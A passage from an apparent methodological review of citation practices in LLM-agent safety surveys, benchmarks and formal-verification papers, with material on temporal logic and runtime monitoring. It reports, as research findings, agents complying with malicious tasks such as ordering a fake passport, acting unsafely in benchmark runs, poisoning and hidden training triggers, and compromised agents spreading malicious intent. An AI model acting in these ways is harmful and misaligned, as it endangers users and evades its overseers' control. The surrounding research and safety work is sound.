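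Selection also depended on venue. Papers from twelve named venues qualified regardless of citation count, while other papers from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations. AAMAS, a conference of the older agents research community, is not one of the twelve, so a pre-2025 paper on LLM agents published there had to meet a citation minimum that did not apply to one from a machine learning conference.

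The search returned 1,634 records, including duplicates, and 1,121 without them. Screening by title and abstract removed 808 of these because they were not about agents, were not about security, or were position papers. Reading the full text removed another 197. There is no separate count of papers on the security of agents that do not use an LLM, so it is unclear how much recent work from the older tradition the subject rule removed.

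*Trustworthy Agentic AI* is the only one of the four surveys whose coverage of older work would change much without a start date. Plaat and colleagues set no start date. The other two surveys set one, but they also require papers to concern LLMs, which would exclude work from the 1990s anyway.

### What the reference lists contain

Surveys can cite any paper as background, even one that their inclusion rules would exclude from the review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* searched for papers from about 2018 onward, but 11 of its 79 references are older. These include a 1988 paper on how to organise software development and a 2006 paper on adding random noise to data to protect privacy.

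Hand counts of three complete lists gave these results.

| Survey | References | First published by 2019 | Autonomous agents | Multi-agent systems | BDI agents | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaat and colleagues | 353 | about 75 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and colleagues | 79 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | 180 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

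The three reference lists have 612 entries in total, and about 114 of them (19%) are older works. This share is not especially low, since about the same percentage of references would be more than six years old if authors cited evenly from a literature that doubled every two and a half years. But only seven of the 114 older works (just over 1% of all references) are about autonomous agents or multi-agent systems, and none is mainly about BDI agents or model checking. Two of the three surveys cite at least one work from the four literatures.

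The count of about 75 for Plaat and colleagues includes a book on the chess computer Deep Blue that first came out in 2002 but is listed as 2022. By printed dates, the count is 74. The three works on autonomous agents are Russell and Norvig's textbook, a 1999 chapter by Wooldridge, and a 1990 paper by Rodney Brooks, who built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. The other three are textbooks on multi-agent systems and multi-robot systems. Wooldridge's chapter describes BDI agents among other designs.

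Six more works in the list are borderline: Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, two papers by Luc Steels on how agents develop shared vocabularies and representations, and three texts on agent-based modelling. Counting them would double the total to twelve, or 3.4% of the list.

The list also gives the pages that cite each work. The survey cites five of the six core works only in one introductory paragraph about the meaning of "agent", and the sixth only on one later page. Minsky's book, one of the Steels papers, and a 1986 paper by the political scientist Robert Axelrod on how norms evolve each appear on three pages. So much of the older work that recurs in the body of the survey comes from social science and simulation, which fits its subject, since Plaat and colleagues devote a large part of the text to simulated societies of LLM agents.

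The table omits *From Language to Action* because its count excludes the first 25 of its 218 references, which introduce language models, prompting and early LLM agents. Of the remaining 193, 15 date from 2019 or earlier, and all 15 describe datasets or benchmarks, such as a 2018 collection of questions that require combining information from several documents. Old datasets are still cited because people still run systems on them. The only reference on BDI agents is a 2025 paper that combines them with LLMs to control and explain a robot's behaviour.

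### Older security research as background

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports 186 references, 70 of them background, but its printed list has 180 entries, including at least four repeats. All 22 of its pre-2020 references are background, and they make up about a third of that group.

Thirteen of the 22 are on the security and privacy of machine learning. They describe, for example, how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and how an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in training data or copy a model by querying it. Four are on AI alignment, two on language models and two on distributed computing. Only one is a classic of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information, which set out the principle that a program should have no more access than its job requires.

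Of the 22 works, 19 first appeared in 2013 or later, so decades of earlier computer security research do not make up for the missing agent research. The pre-2020 background is mostly recent machine learning research, which is appropriate for many of the attacks. Poisoning an LLM's training data, for example, is much the same as poisoning an image classifier's in 2017, and a paper can explain the attack without citing a textbook on BDI agents.

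The choice is more surprising for systems of several agents. The survey treats multi-agent coordination as a separate layer with its own attacks and defences, and the older works it cites on reaching agreement are from distributed computing. Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper on the "Byzantine generals" is about how computers can agree on a plan when some of them may send false messages, and a 1999 paper by Castro and Liskov gives a practical method for doing so. These sources suit the problem of a faulty or hostile participant. Research on multi-agent systems also covered cases in which no agent is faulty but the agents have different goals, and the survey cites no older source on these.

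Syed and colleagues cite a different mix of older work. They cite Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey to show how old the word "agent" is. Their other older references are eight works on alignment, three on privacy and data protection, three on explaining or documenting models, one on software development and one on how neural networks forget. Several of the alignment works are about agents in a broad sense. Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", for instance, argues that goal-seeking systems of many kinds would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. It belongs to a separate tradition from the research on how to program and coordinate agents, but a wider definition of "older agent research" would include works like it and raise the count for this survey.

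### A survey that starts from both periods

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* shows what happens when a survey sets out to cover the whole history. The Semantic Web was a proposal from the early 2000s to publish information online in a form that programs could interpret reliably. The survey follows the idea of a web of cooperating agents from 1990 to 2026, and its authors give a breakdown of its 155 references by period:

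| Period | References (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 20 |
| 2000–2015 | 35 |
| 2017–2024 | 42 |
| November 2024–August 2026 | 58 |

At least 55 references, or 35%, are therefore older works, and some of the 42 may be as well. In the three lists counted by hand, the share was 12% to 22%. The breakdown is by period, so it does not show how many references belong to each of the four literatures. The 2000–2015 group mixes agent research with work on the Semantic Web, which is not one of the four.

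This survey also used snowballing, but from different starting points. It began with the standard works of each community, including Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey and a 2009 textbook by Wooldridge, as well as the specifications of two recent protocols for LLM agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traced citations from three papers, the earliest from 2022. Someone who starts snowballing from recent papers on LLM agents will find older agent research only if those papers cite it.

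The historical survey also explains that it did not rely on keywords because the communities it covers publish in separate venues, which makes an exhaustive keyword search difficult. If so, a search designed around LLM vocabulary and machine learning venues could miss related agent research, even from the same year.

Even this survey omits multi-agent reinforcement learning, because that has a large literature of its own. It also omits work on an agent's internal abilities that has no bearing on how agents interact. Its examples of such work are all from LLM research, but a strict reading would also exclude much of the work on how a BDI agent chooses its intentions. A survey that covers a broad span of years may therefore still omit some of the four older literatures.

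The survey also uses OpenAlex to measure how much each generation published. It counts papers matching certain phrases per 100,000 computer science works, and repeats each count with two alternative searches.

| Generation | Main search phrases | Peak per 100,000 works | Range across the three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platforms | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 (2003) | 29.2–43.6 |
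| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 (2008) | 84.9–161.8 |
| LLM agents | "agentic AI" | 806.6 (January–May 2026) | 679.7–1,444.0 |

FIPA set standards for agent software around 2000, and "FIPA ACL" was its language for messages between agents. The latest peak is 16 to 49 times the first one, depending on which searches one compares. This does not mean that the older field was that much smaller, because "agent communication language" names a single topic within it, while "agentic AI" is a fashionable label for a whole area. A fairer comparison would use "multi-agent system", a subject that has attracted substantial research for more than two decades, according to the paper.

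The figures are more useful as a measure of recent growth. The share for "agentic AI" was 272.7 in 2025 and roughly three times as high in the first five months of 2026. Some of that rise will be existing research under a new name, but anyone surveying the area still has to deal with the large number of papers.

### Whether a new technology needs a start date

Having that many papers to review is one good reason for a survey to set a start date. The security survey had 1,121 distinct records to screen and one person to classify the papers that passed screening. Adding thirty years of research on trust and security among software agents would have made the job much larger. A start date also lets someone else repeat the search and compare results. If the question is which attacks work against LLM agents, papers written before such agents existed contain no experiments that could answer it.

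These reasons justify leaving older work out of the set of papers under review, but they do not justify claims about work outside it. A search that begins in 2021 can show that few recent papers offer a certain defence, but not that nobody has worked on the underlying problem.

The security survey makes a claim of this second sort when it states that agentic AI lacks formal security models like those for cryptographic protocols. It calls for a formal language to specify agents' behaviour, a model of what attackers can do, and theorems that let proofs about single agents combine into proofs about a group. That passage cites no earlier formal model of agents, yet Rao and Georgeff's logic, one of the sources of the BDI design, was a formal language for specifying agents' behaviour. The logic would not have met the whole request, because it does not model attackers and it assumes explicit beliefs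 and goals, which nobody can simply read out of a language model. A short comparison would have shown readers which parts of the problem are new.

The survey also describes three incidents or attack patterns as having "no direct analogues" in traditional software security or the safety of ordinary LLMs. In one of them, a compromised agent spreads malicious intent to other agents that trust it. The Byzantine generals problem, which appears in the survey's references, is at least a partial precedent. It differs in that a Byzantine participant only deceives the others, while a compromised LLM agent may be able to make them malicious too. The claim of novelty may still be right, but a search of recent papers on LLM agents cannot test it.

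Chowa and colleagues' question about classical agents raises the same difficulty, because comparing two kinds of agent requires evidence about both. A survey could keep the start date for its main search and run a small search with no start date for each comparison or claim that something is new or missing. A few well-chosen references might be enough, and they would add little to a list of 180 or 353.

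This argument is weaker for instructions hidden in a web page. Older agent research may have little to offer there, because the programs of the 1990s did not generally follow instructions in the text they read. The argument is much stronger for negotiation, norms, delegation and the specification of permitted behaviour, where older research addressed closely related problems.

### What a survey's list shows about the papers it covers

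A survey's reference list includes the papers it reviews but not the works those papers cite. The 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* could all cite Wooldridge and Jennings without that work appearing in the survey's list. For example, the survey cites *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which cites eight older agent works, none of which are in the survey's own list.

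Surveys may also link to older research indirectly, through recent papers they cite. Syed and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that covers both symbolic agents, such as BDI agents, and those built on neural networks. Plaat and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of social dilemmas by Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, two of whom wrote the 1995 survey of intelligent agents. They also cite two 2024 papers on using LLMs to reason about norms in multi-agent systems. A count of pre-2020 citations misses these links, so a low count does not mean that a survey has no connection to the older field.

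Survey reference lists are therefore better evidence of what newcomers will find than of how many papers on LLM agents cite the older research. Plaat and colleagues say they hope to make it easier for new researchers to enter the field. A student who starts with their survey will find six core works of older agent research among its 353 references, five of them cited in a single paragraph. If the student then searches from the survey's newer references, the older work will be even harder to find.

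## Reference lists of safety benchmarks and risk reports for LLM agents

Unlike surveys, benchmark papers don't have to follow an inclusion rule or cover a literature, so their authors cite what they think their tests need. Their reference lists are therefore a better guide than those of surveys to what safety researchers use in their own experiments.

The hand count for benchmarks began with nine papers chosen in advance: four early benchmarks (ToolEmu, R-Judge, AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench), OpenAgentSafety from 2025, and the first four papers from 2026 returned by a search for "LLM agent safety benchmark". The totals cover only R-Judge, AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench and OpenAgentSafety, because complete reference lists were not available for the other five.

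*LITMUS* (2026), which has 819 high-risk test cases on a real operating system, is the only new benchmark among the 2026 papers. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audits existing benchmarks, while *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) are surveys. The early and later papers would not have been directly comparable even with complete lists. The loss of ToolEmu matters more, since it is the only work that all four remaining papers cite.

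Those four papers test different things:

- Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, collected 569 records of agents at work and asked 11 language models whether the agent in each record had behaved safely. Only GPT-4o did clearly better than random guessing.
- Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and made 440 by varying the wording. Many models complied without any trick to get round their safety training.
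- Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, ran 16 agents through 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. None behaved safely in more than 60% of them.
- Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, gave agents 356 tasks with real tools, including a web browser and a file system, and simulated colleagues to talk to. Depending on the model, agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the runs that reached a risky point.

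### What the four lists contain

| Paper | First posted | References | First published by 2019 | Autonomous agents | Multi-agent systems | BDI agents | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | January 2024 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | October 2024 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | December 2024 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
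| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | July 2025 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 186 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the three early papers (33%) cites older agent research. Two of the three papers' 133 combined references (1.5%) are to such research. OpenAgentSafety, the only paper in the later set, cites none.

This difference is not evidence of a trend. If citation habits had not changed and exactly one of the four papers cited the older research, there would be a 75% chance that it was one of the three early ones. The reference shares don't show a trend either, because at the early papers' rate of 1.5%, a list of 53 references would contain no older agent research about 45% of the time.

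The shortage of older work of any kind is clearer. Only 2% of the 186 references date from 2019 or earlier, compared with 19% in the three surveys above. AgentHarm cites nothing from before 2022. If the benchmarks and reports cited evenly from all relevant literature, a share this low would mean that literature doubled about every ten months. That rate is plausible for agent safety, which barely existed in 2022, but much too fast for AI research as a whole. The benchmarks and reports therefore cite mainly work from their own new area.

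The two older works that are not about agents have practical uses. Agent-SafetyBench cites a 2018 database of intensive-care patients, probably because it reuses test cases from GuardAgent, an earlier project on agent safety. OpenAgentSafety cites a 2010 encyclopedia entry on the Mann–Whitney U test, the statistical test it uses to compare models. (R-Judge also cites an undated Wikipedia article on a correlation coefficient, which the count does not treat as older.)

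None of the four papers cites any pre-2020 work on reinforcement learning, computer security or AI safety. The surveys took many of their older references from security and alignment, so the benchmark papers leave out more than agent theory. In one R-Judge example, a user leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent also turns off the security cameras. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described this type of accident as a "negative side effect", but R-Judge does not cite it. Half of the few older works in these lists are about agents, so the complaint that safety researchers ignore research on agents in particular does not fit the lists well.

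The lists do link indirectly to the older research. Agent-SafetyBench and OpenAgentSafety both cite R-Judge, which cites Wooldridge and Jennings. OpenAgentSafety also cites the survey by Plaat and colleagues, which cites six core works of older agent research. But it cites the survey only to support a remark that companies release agents without studying how they fail.

### The sentence in R-Judge

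R-Judge's two older references are Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey and Pattie Maes's "Agents that reduce work and information overload", which first appeared in 1994. The related-work section says that the abilities of LLMs "propel the development of intelligent agents" and cites both works after that phrase. The next sentence is about work from 2023.

Yuan and colleagues cite the two older works perfunctorily, and removing both references would change nothing else in the paper. They represent an agent's run as a user's instruction followed by rounds of thought, action and feedback, a format they take from ReAct, a recent method for LLM agents. They wrote their own rules for the safety labels.

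Maes's paper could have been more useful to R-Judge, which is about personal agents that handle a user's messages, files and money. Maes wrote about software assistants that sorted e-mail and scheduled meetings, and considered when such an assistant should act without asking. Each assistant estimated its confidence in a proposed action, and the user set two thresholds. If its confidence was above the higher threshold, the assistant acted without asking. Between the two, it suggested the action and waited for approval, and below the lower one, it left the matter to the user.

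Similarly, R-Judge's annotators had to decide whether an agent was safe if it carried out a risky request without asking for confirmation. Their rule is that the agent should ask even when the user has specified the risky action. This rule matters to the results because one of GPT-4o's errors was to label a record safe after recognising that the agent should have asked.

By contrast, AgentHarm's standard instructions tell the agent not to ask the user questions, and Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their grading can miss a correct run in which the agent asks for more information.

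Agent-SafetyBench penalises agents for acting on incomplete information, for example by e-mailing "John" when the address book contains two people of that name. However, its standard instructions tell the agent that the user will not talk to it again and that it must finish the task on its own. An agent could still stop and ask which John the user meant, but the instructions encourage it to guess. On average, agents were safe in 18% of these test cases, compared with 38.5% overall. Part of that gap may come from the instructions rather than from poor judgement.

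A theory could add a rule for when an agent should ask a question. Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess causes a loss *L*, and asking causes a loss *c*. Asking is better whenever (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. With two Johns and no other clue, *p* is one half, so the agent should ask unless the loss from asking is more than half the loss from a misdirected e-mail. If the agent is 99% sure and a mistake would be easy to fix, it should act without asking. Eric Horvitz worked out decision rules of this kind for office software in 1999. Such a rule would give benchmark designers a reason to penalise failing to ask in some cases and asking needlessly in others. Neither R-Judge's rule nor the instructions in the other two benchmarks depend on how likely a mistake is.

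### Why a benchmark paper may need little theory

Most of a benchmark paper's references serve a specific purpose. OpenAgentSafety includes 24 of its 53 references for a table that compares it with earlier work, and eight more to identify the language models it tests or uses as judges. Nothing from the 1990s could serve either purpose. Agent-SafetyBench likewise compares itself with eight benchmarks, all dated 2024 in its reference list.

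A benchmark can also treat the agent as a black box. Its designers need to know which tools the agent called and what happened next, but they don't need an account of its beliefs or intentions. AgentHarm explains in a single clause that LLM agents "use external tools and can execute multi-stage tasks", which is enough for its purposes, and a citation to Wooldridge and Jennings there would have been perfunctory.

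The relevance of older agent research also depends on which risks a benchmark tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that benchmarks disproportionately test risks imposed from outside the agent rather than risks that arise within it. Older agent theory is of little use for testing whether a model will refuse to order a fake passport. It would be more relevant to an agent that keeps pursuing a goal after the reason for it has gone, since research on BDI agents directly addressed when to drop an intention. Low citation of that research may therefore be appropriate for existing benchmarks but also reflect a gap in what they test.

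These reasons explain why benchmark authors can do without a theory of how agents work inside, but they are weaker for defining and measuring safe behaviour, which every benchmark has to do. The taxonomy paper checked whether benchmarks rank models in the same order and found no evidence that they do. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was only 0.10. Some disagreement is expected, because a model that refuses malicious requests may still be careless with files. Even so, a model's rank on one benchmark is little evidence of its general safety, and clearer definitions would at least show which benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing.

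Older formal work can provide such definitions when the task is precise enough. The benchmark PlanBench, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews, tests language models on planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language from the late 1990s. PDDL specifies exactly what each action requires and changes, so a program can check whether a plan works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also cites Agent-SafetyBench's result that no agent scored above 60% as a reason to pursue formal verification. So researchers interested in verification are using the benchmarks, although none of the four benchmark papers cites classic work on model checking.

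### A report about groups of agents

The four benchmarks each test one LLM agent at a time, although OpenAgentSafety adds simulated people. This is a good reason for their papers to cite no research on multi-agent systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, is much closer to that field in subject. It divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and discusses seven risk factors, including information asymmetries, network effects, and commitment and trust.

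Research on multi-agent systems has covered several of these topics for decades. Reid Smith's contract net of 1980 let programs distribute tasks by announcing them and inviting bids. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) examined how to design negotiation between programs with different goals. In his doctoral thesis of the same year, Stephen Marsh tried to define trust in a way that a program could calculate.

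But a paper can cover the same subject as older research without citing it, as the security survey does in its layer on multi-agent coordination. This count does not include the references in the report by Hammond and colleagues, so it cannot show which older results the report uses or whether its references differ from those of the benchmarks.

Anyone counting citations of pre-2020 agent research will need to separate work on multi-agent systems from work in game theory and economics, which also study conflict, collusion and trust. The word "commitment" is especially easy to misread. For a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent it means sticking to its own plan, while in game theory it usually means binding oneself to make a promise or threat credible. A reference list could cite many older works on cooperation but very little research on how to build software agents.

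### Two design choices in OpenAgentSafety

OpenAgentSafety is a good case for testing whether older results matter to a benchmark, because it describes in detail its two methods for deciding what is unsafe. After the agent finishes a task, a script written for that task checks the files, databases and websites for a particular harm, such as a deleted file. A language model, GPT-4.1, also reads the record of the agent's thoughts and actions and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely.

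The scripts check only the final state, so they can miss violations of safety properties. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished these properties, which require that something bad never happens, from those that require something good to happen eventually. Nothing that happens later in a run can undo a violation of a safety property. Suppose an agent makes a private code repository public and then makes it private again ten minutes later. The final state is the same as if the agent had done nothing, but anyone could have copied the code in the meantime. A final-state check may also not show whether a manager approved an e-mail before or after the agent sent it.

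Vijayvargiya and colleagues recognise that the scripts miss some unsafe behaviour, especially failed attempts, so they use a language model, GPT-4.1, to catch it. But the model also misses a lot. Two people labelled a random sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o. Among the runs they thought had reached a risky point, they judged 90% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 judged only 45% unsafe. One pattern it often missed was an agent carrying out an unsafe request with its tools without ever saying it agreed to.

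Runtime verification would suit that pattern well. A tool call is an event in the log, and a program can compare it with a written rule whatever the agent says. OpenAgentSafety already saves the log of each run, and building it already involved writing a script for each of the 80 tasks on which the rest are based, so adding rules would take moderate extra work. Such rules would not help with every task, because a program cannot easily tell whether a message is abusive or a decision unfair.

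AgentHarm's grading script for the fake passport task checks that the agent searched for a seller, opened a web page and sent an e-mail, in that order. A script that requires one sequence can mark a valid run as wrong, because there may be other ways to complete the task. Temporal logic, the usual language for stating properties in model checking, lets an author require only the ordering that matters, for example that the agent finds the seller's address before it sends the e-mail.

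The other design choice is how to treat runs that never reach the risk. If an agent cannot log in to a website, it cannot leak a document from it, and a script that checks the final state will mark the run as safe. Model checking has long had the same problem. The property "every request gets an answer" holds in a system where no request is ever made. In the 1990s, researchers developed automatic ways to detect such results, which they call vacuous.

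To keep early failures from counting as safe behavior, Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude runs that a language model labels as failures. This reverses the order of two models. Across all tasks, DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe in 32% and GPT-5 in 34%. Among only the runs that reached a risky point, DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe in 63% and GPT-5 in 53%. DeepSeek-R1 had looked slightly safer because it failed early in nearly half of its tasks.

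They therefore reached the right idea without the older research, but their way of detecting failures is unreliable. In the sample that people also labelled, GPT-4.1 classed 42% of runs as failures, while the people classed only 21% as failures. Work on vacuity suggests defining in advance the event that exposes the agent to the risk, such as opening the file that contains a malicious command or receiving a colleague's improper request. A program could then look for that event in the log, so a language model wouldn't have to judge how far the agent got.

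Chen and colleagues' audit asked how much of the possible unsafe behaviour a benchmark covers, a question even closer to model checking. They used a language model to turn a benchmark's test cases into short safety rules, gave an agent those rules, and tested it on newly generated cases. Across three benchmarks, including AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench, the agent still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases. Their review of related work covers agent benchmarks, red-teaming and prompting, but not model checking or the long history of research on how thoroughly tests cover a program.

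An exhaustive search could do part of this job. With ten tools and at most four calls in a row, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 possible sequences of calls, which a computer can list in a moment. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model propose 25 types of unsafe pattern and write 20 test cases for each. Their method has the advantage of varying the details of each call and the wording of the user's request, which can take unlimited forms. They do not claim that it finds everything. Comparing its output with the full list would show which sequences the test cases missed.

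## Papers that bring formal verification to LLM agents

Papers that try to prove something about an LLM agent, or that check its actions against a formal rule, have a much stronger reason to cite classic work on model checking than benchmark papers, which can do without it. Among safety papers, they should be the most likely to draw on older verification research.

### A review of 38 studies

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, is a systematic review of research on specifying, verifying or enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. In May 2026 they searched six databases for such papers from 2022 to 2026 and found 71 distinct records, which one reviewer screened down to 38 studies. The review classifies the studies by the method each uses.

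| Basis of the method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 13 |
| Heuristics, such as asking a language model to judge a plan | 9 |
| None (agent designs and general surveys) | 6 |
| Graphs and automata | 4 |
| Theorem proving | 4 |
| Classical planning languages | 3 |
| Probabilistic models | 1 |

Two studies each appear in two rows, so 24 of the 38 are based at least partly on a formal method. These methods are all decades older than LLM agents, so most of the studies depend on older research, whether or not they cite it.

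Screening by title and abstract removed 24 records. Nine concerned classical AI planning without an LLM, four fell outside the range of years, eight had no planning or verification component, and three were inaccessible or not in English. The rules behind the first two groups would also exclude a 2006 paper on model checking BDI agents. It is unclear from the counts whether the 13 records in those groups included any such paper, because classical planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is a related but different field.

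Few older papers could have reached screening, because all eight search strings contain at least one year from 2023 to 2025 as a keyword, and seven also mention LLMs. The four exclusions by date therefore greatly understate how much older work the searches kept out.

The search also missed recent papers. Dantas and colleagues repeated it in September 2026, and three of them screened the 37 records it returned and agreed that 11 relevant ones were missing from the review. These included *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), although a search string had contained its name, and a paper on runtime verification and language models by Angelo Ferrando, who has long worked on monitoring robots and multi-agent systems. The review may therefore miss some of the papers most closely linked to older agent research.

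### "Authenticate before reading data" as a formula

A short example shows what it means to use the older work. Suppose an office agent must log in before it reads customer data. Let *auth* be true at the step where the agent logs in, and *read* at a step where it reads data. In temporal logic, the rule is

¬*read* W *auth*

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W is the "weak until" operator. The formula means that nothing is read before a login, and that nothing is read at all if there is never a login. A program can check this one action at a time.

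| Step | First run | Result so far | Second run | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | undecided | search | undecided |
| 2 | log in | satisfied | read | violated |
| 3 | read | satisfied | log in | violated |
| 4 | send e-mail | satisfied | send e-mail | violated |

Both runs contain the same four actions, so a check that only looked for a login somewhere in the log would pass both. In the second run, the login at step 3 comes too late to repair the violation. The checking program only needs to store whether the rule is undecided, satisfied or violated, so its work per action does not grow with the length of the run.

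The example relies on two older results. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for reasoning about programs. The usual version of the logic describes infinite sequences of steps, which suits an operating system meant to run forever. An agent's task ends, so it fits the version for finite sequences, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi worked out in 2013. The difference matters for a rule such as "the step after every tool call checks the output". An infinite sequence always has a next step, but an agent's run can stop right after a tool call, and under the standard finite reading the agent has then broken the rule.

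Dantas and colleagues cite the 2013 paper in their definition of a safe plan. Their main measure, the share of tasks an agent completes both correctly and safely, depends on that definition. The citation is therefore substantive, even though a survey doesn't run a verification algorithm.

Anyone using the older theory still has to choose which formula to write. The review's example is G(¬*auth* → ¬*access*), where G means "at every step" and the arrow means "implies". It forbids access at any step where the agent is not authenticated. This works if *auth* describes a lasting condition, such as being logged in. If *auth* marks only the moment of login, as in the table, the formula rejects the first run, because *auth* is no longer true at step 3. If an agent logs in, logs out and then reads, the "until" formula accepts the run, but the review's formula with a lasting *auth* rejects it.

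People who write a rule in English may not notice that it is ambiguous, and a language model that translates it may miss the ambiguity too. If the translation is wrong, the checker will check the wrong formula. According to the review, one tool that uses a language model to turn English into temporal logic was right 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.11% of the time when a user could clear up ambiguities.

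### Older work in four reference lists

The hand count for this section covers three systems and the review itself.

- Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that an LLM agent must obey while it runs.
- Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model write a safety policy as a Python function. A separate tool proves that the function meets stated conditions before the function screens any of the agent's actions.
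- Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that an agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervene when that probability is too low.

The count leaves out AgentGuard and *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), for which complete reference lists were not available.

This section separates three kinds of older verification research: the foundations of temporal logic and model checking; runtime verification, which the earlier counts did not list separately; and the verification of agent programs. The third kind includes work by Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues on model checking belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, and MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems by Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues.

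| Paper | References | First published by 2019 | Temporal logic and model checking | Runtime verification | Agent programs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 46 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| VeriGuard | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ProbGuard | 54 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | 76 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 209 | 42 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 18 |

Older works make up 16 of the 133 references (12%) in the three system papers, compared with 2% in the benchmark papers. Only one of the three, ProbGuard, cites the foundations of temporal logic or model checking, although all three are about verification. One of the 12 works the review places in that category, a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic, could equally count as runtime verification, because it introduced a temporal logic for continuous signals in order to monitor them.

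None of the four papers cites the older work on verifying agent programs. The closest citation is in the review, which lists a 2002 paper by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman on alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for describing what a group of agents can bring about together. The model checker MCMAS can check properties written in ATL, but the 2002 paper is about the logic, not agent programs.

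None of the four papers cites the literature on agent programs, as critics of LLM agent research would expect, but this is weak evidence. With only four papers, the true share that cite it could still be as high as 49%. The papers are also not independent, because AgentSpec shares all three of its authors with ProbGuard. The literature on agent programs is also much smaller than the other two. If it made up 5% of the three literatures combined, 24 references picked at random from them would include none of it about 29% of the time. If it made up 10%, the figure would be about 8%.

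### Tools, theorems and names

AgentSpec cites four pre-2020 works but relies on only one, Terence Parr's manual for ANTLR, a parser generator it uses to read its rules. Its related work section gives one sentence each to the other three, which are a 2011 paper by Falcone and colleagues on which properties a program can enforce at runtime, a 2018 survey of runtime verification beyond software, and a 2019 paper on smart contracts.

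An AgentSpec rule consists of an event, a condition to check and a response. To enforce the login rule, a user could choose reading data as the event, write a function that searches the earlier actions for a login, and set the response to "stop". The language has no temporal operators, so users have to write a function like this to check any condition about the order of actions. Even so, Dantas and colleagues list AgentSpec among their evidence that enforcing temporal logic at runtime works.

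The theory behind the 2011 paper could have helped interpret AgentSpec's results. Under that theory, an enforcement program must be sound, meaning that every run it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. With hand-written rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, which is good evidence of soundness on those tasks. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, which may be a small failure of transparency. One rule written by a language model was a clearer failure of transparency, because it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

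The only pre-2020 work that VeriGuard cites is Nagini, a 2018 tool that proves properties of Python programs. Miculicich and colleagues run Nagini "as a black box", but the paper's main claim depends on it because no other part of the system produces a proof. They write what it proves as a Hoare triple, a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, without citing Hoare.

The attack success rate on a fixed set of tests is a poor measure of what the proof adds, because the proof covers every input to the policy function, including inputs that the benchmark never tries. On one set of attacks, the average success rate was 53.5% without a defence and 9.97% with a policy written by a language model. According to the paper, it had already reached 0% before the formal verification step.

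ProbGuard makes the most use of older work. Its running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The system works in four steps:

1. It reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. This technique, predicate abstraction, comes from a 1997 paper by Graf and Saïdi.
2. It counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. In one model, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded steps from a state where the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 16.85%. To avoid treating a possible step as impossible because it was never observed, the system adds one to each count, a standard method for which the paper cites a textbook by Manning and Schütze.
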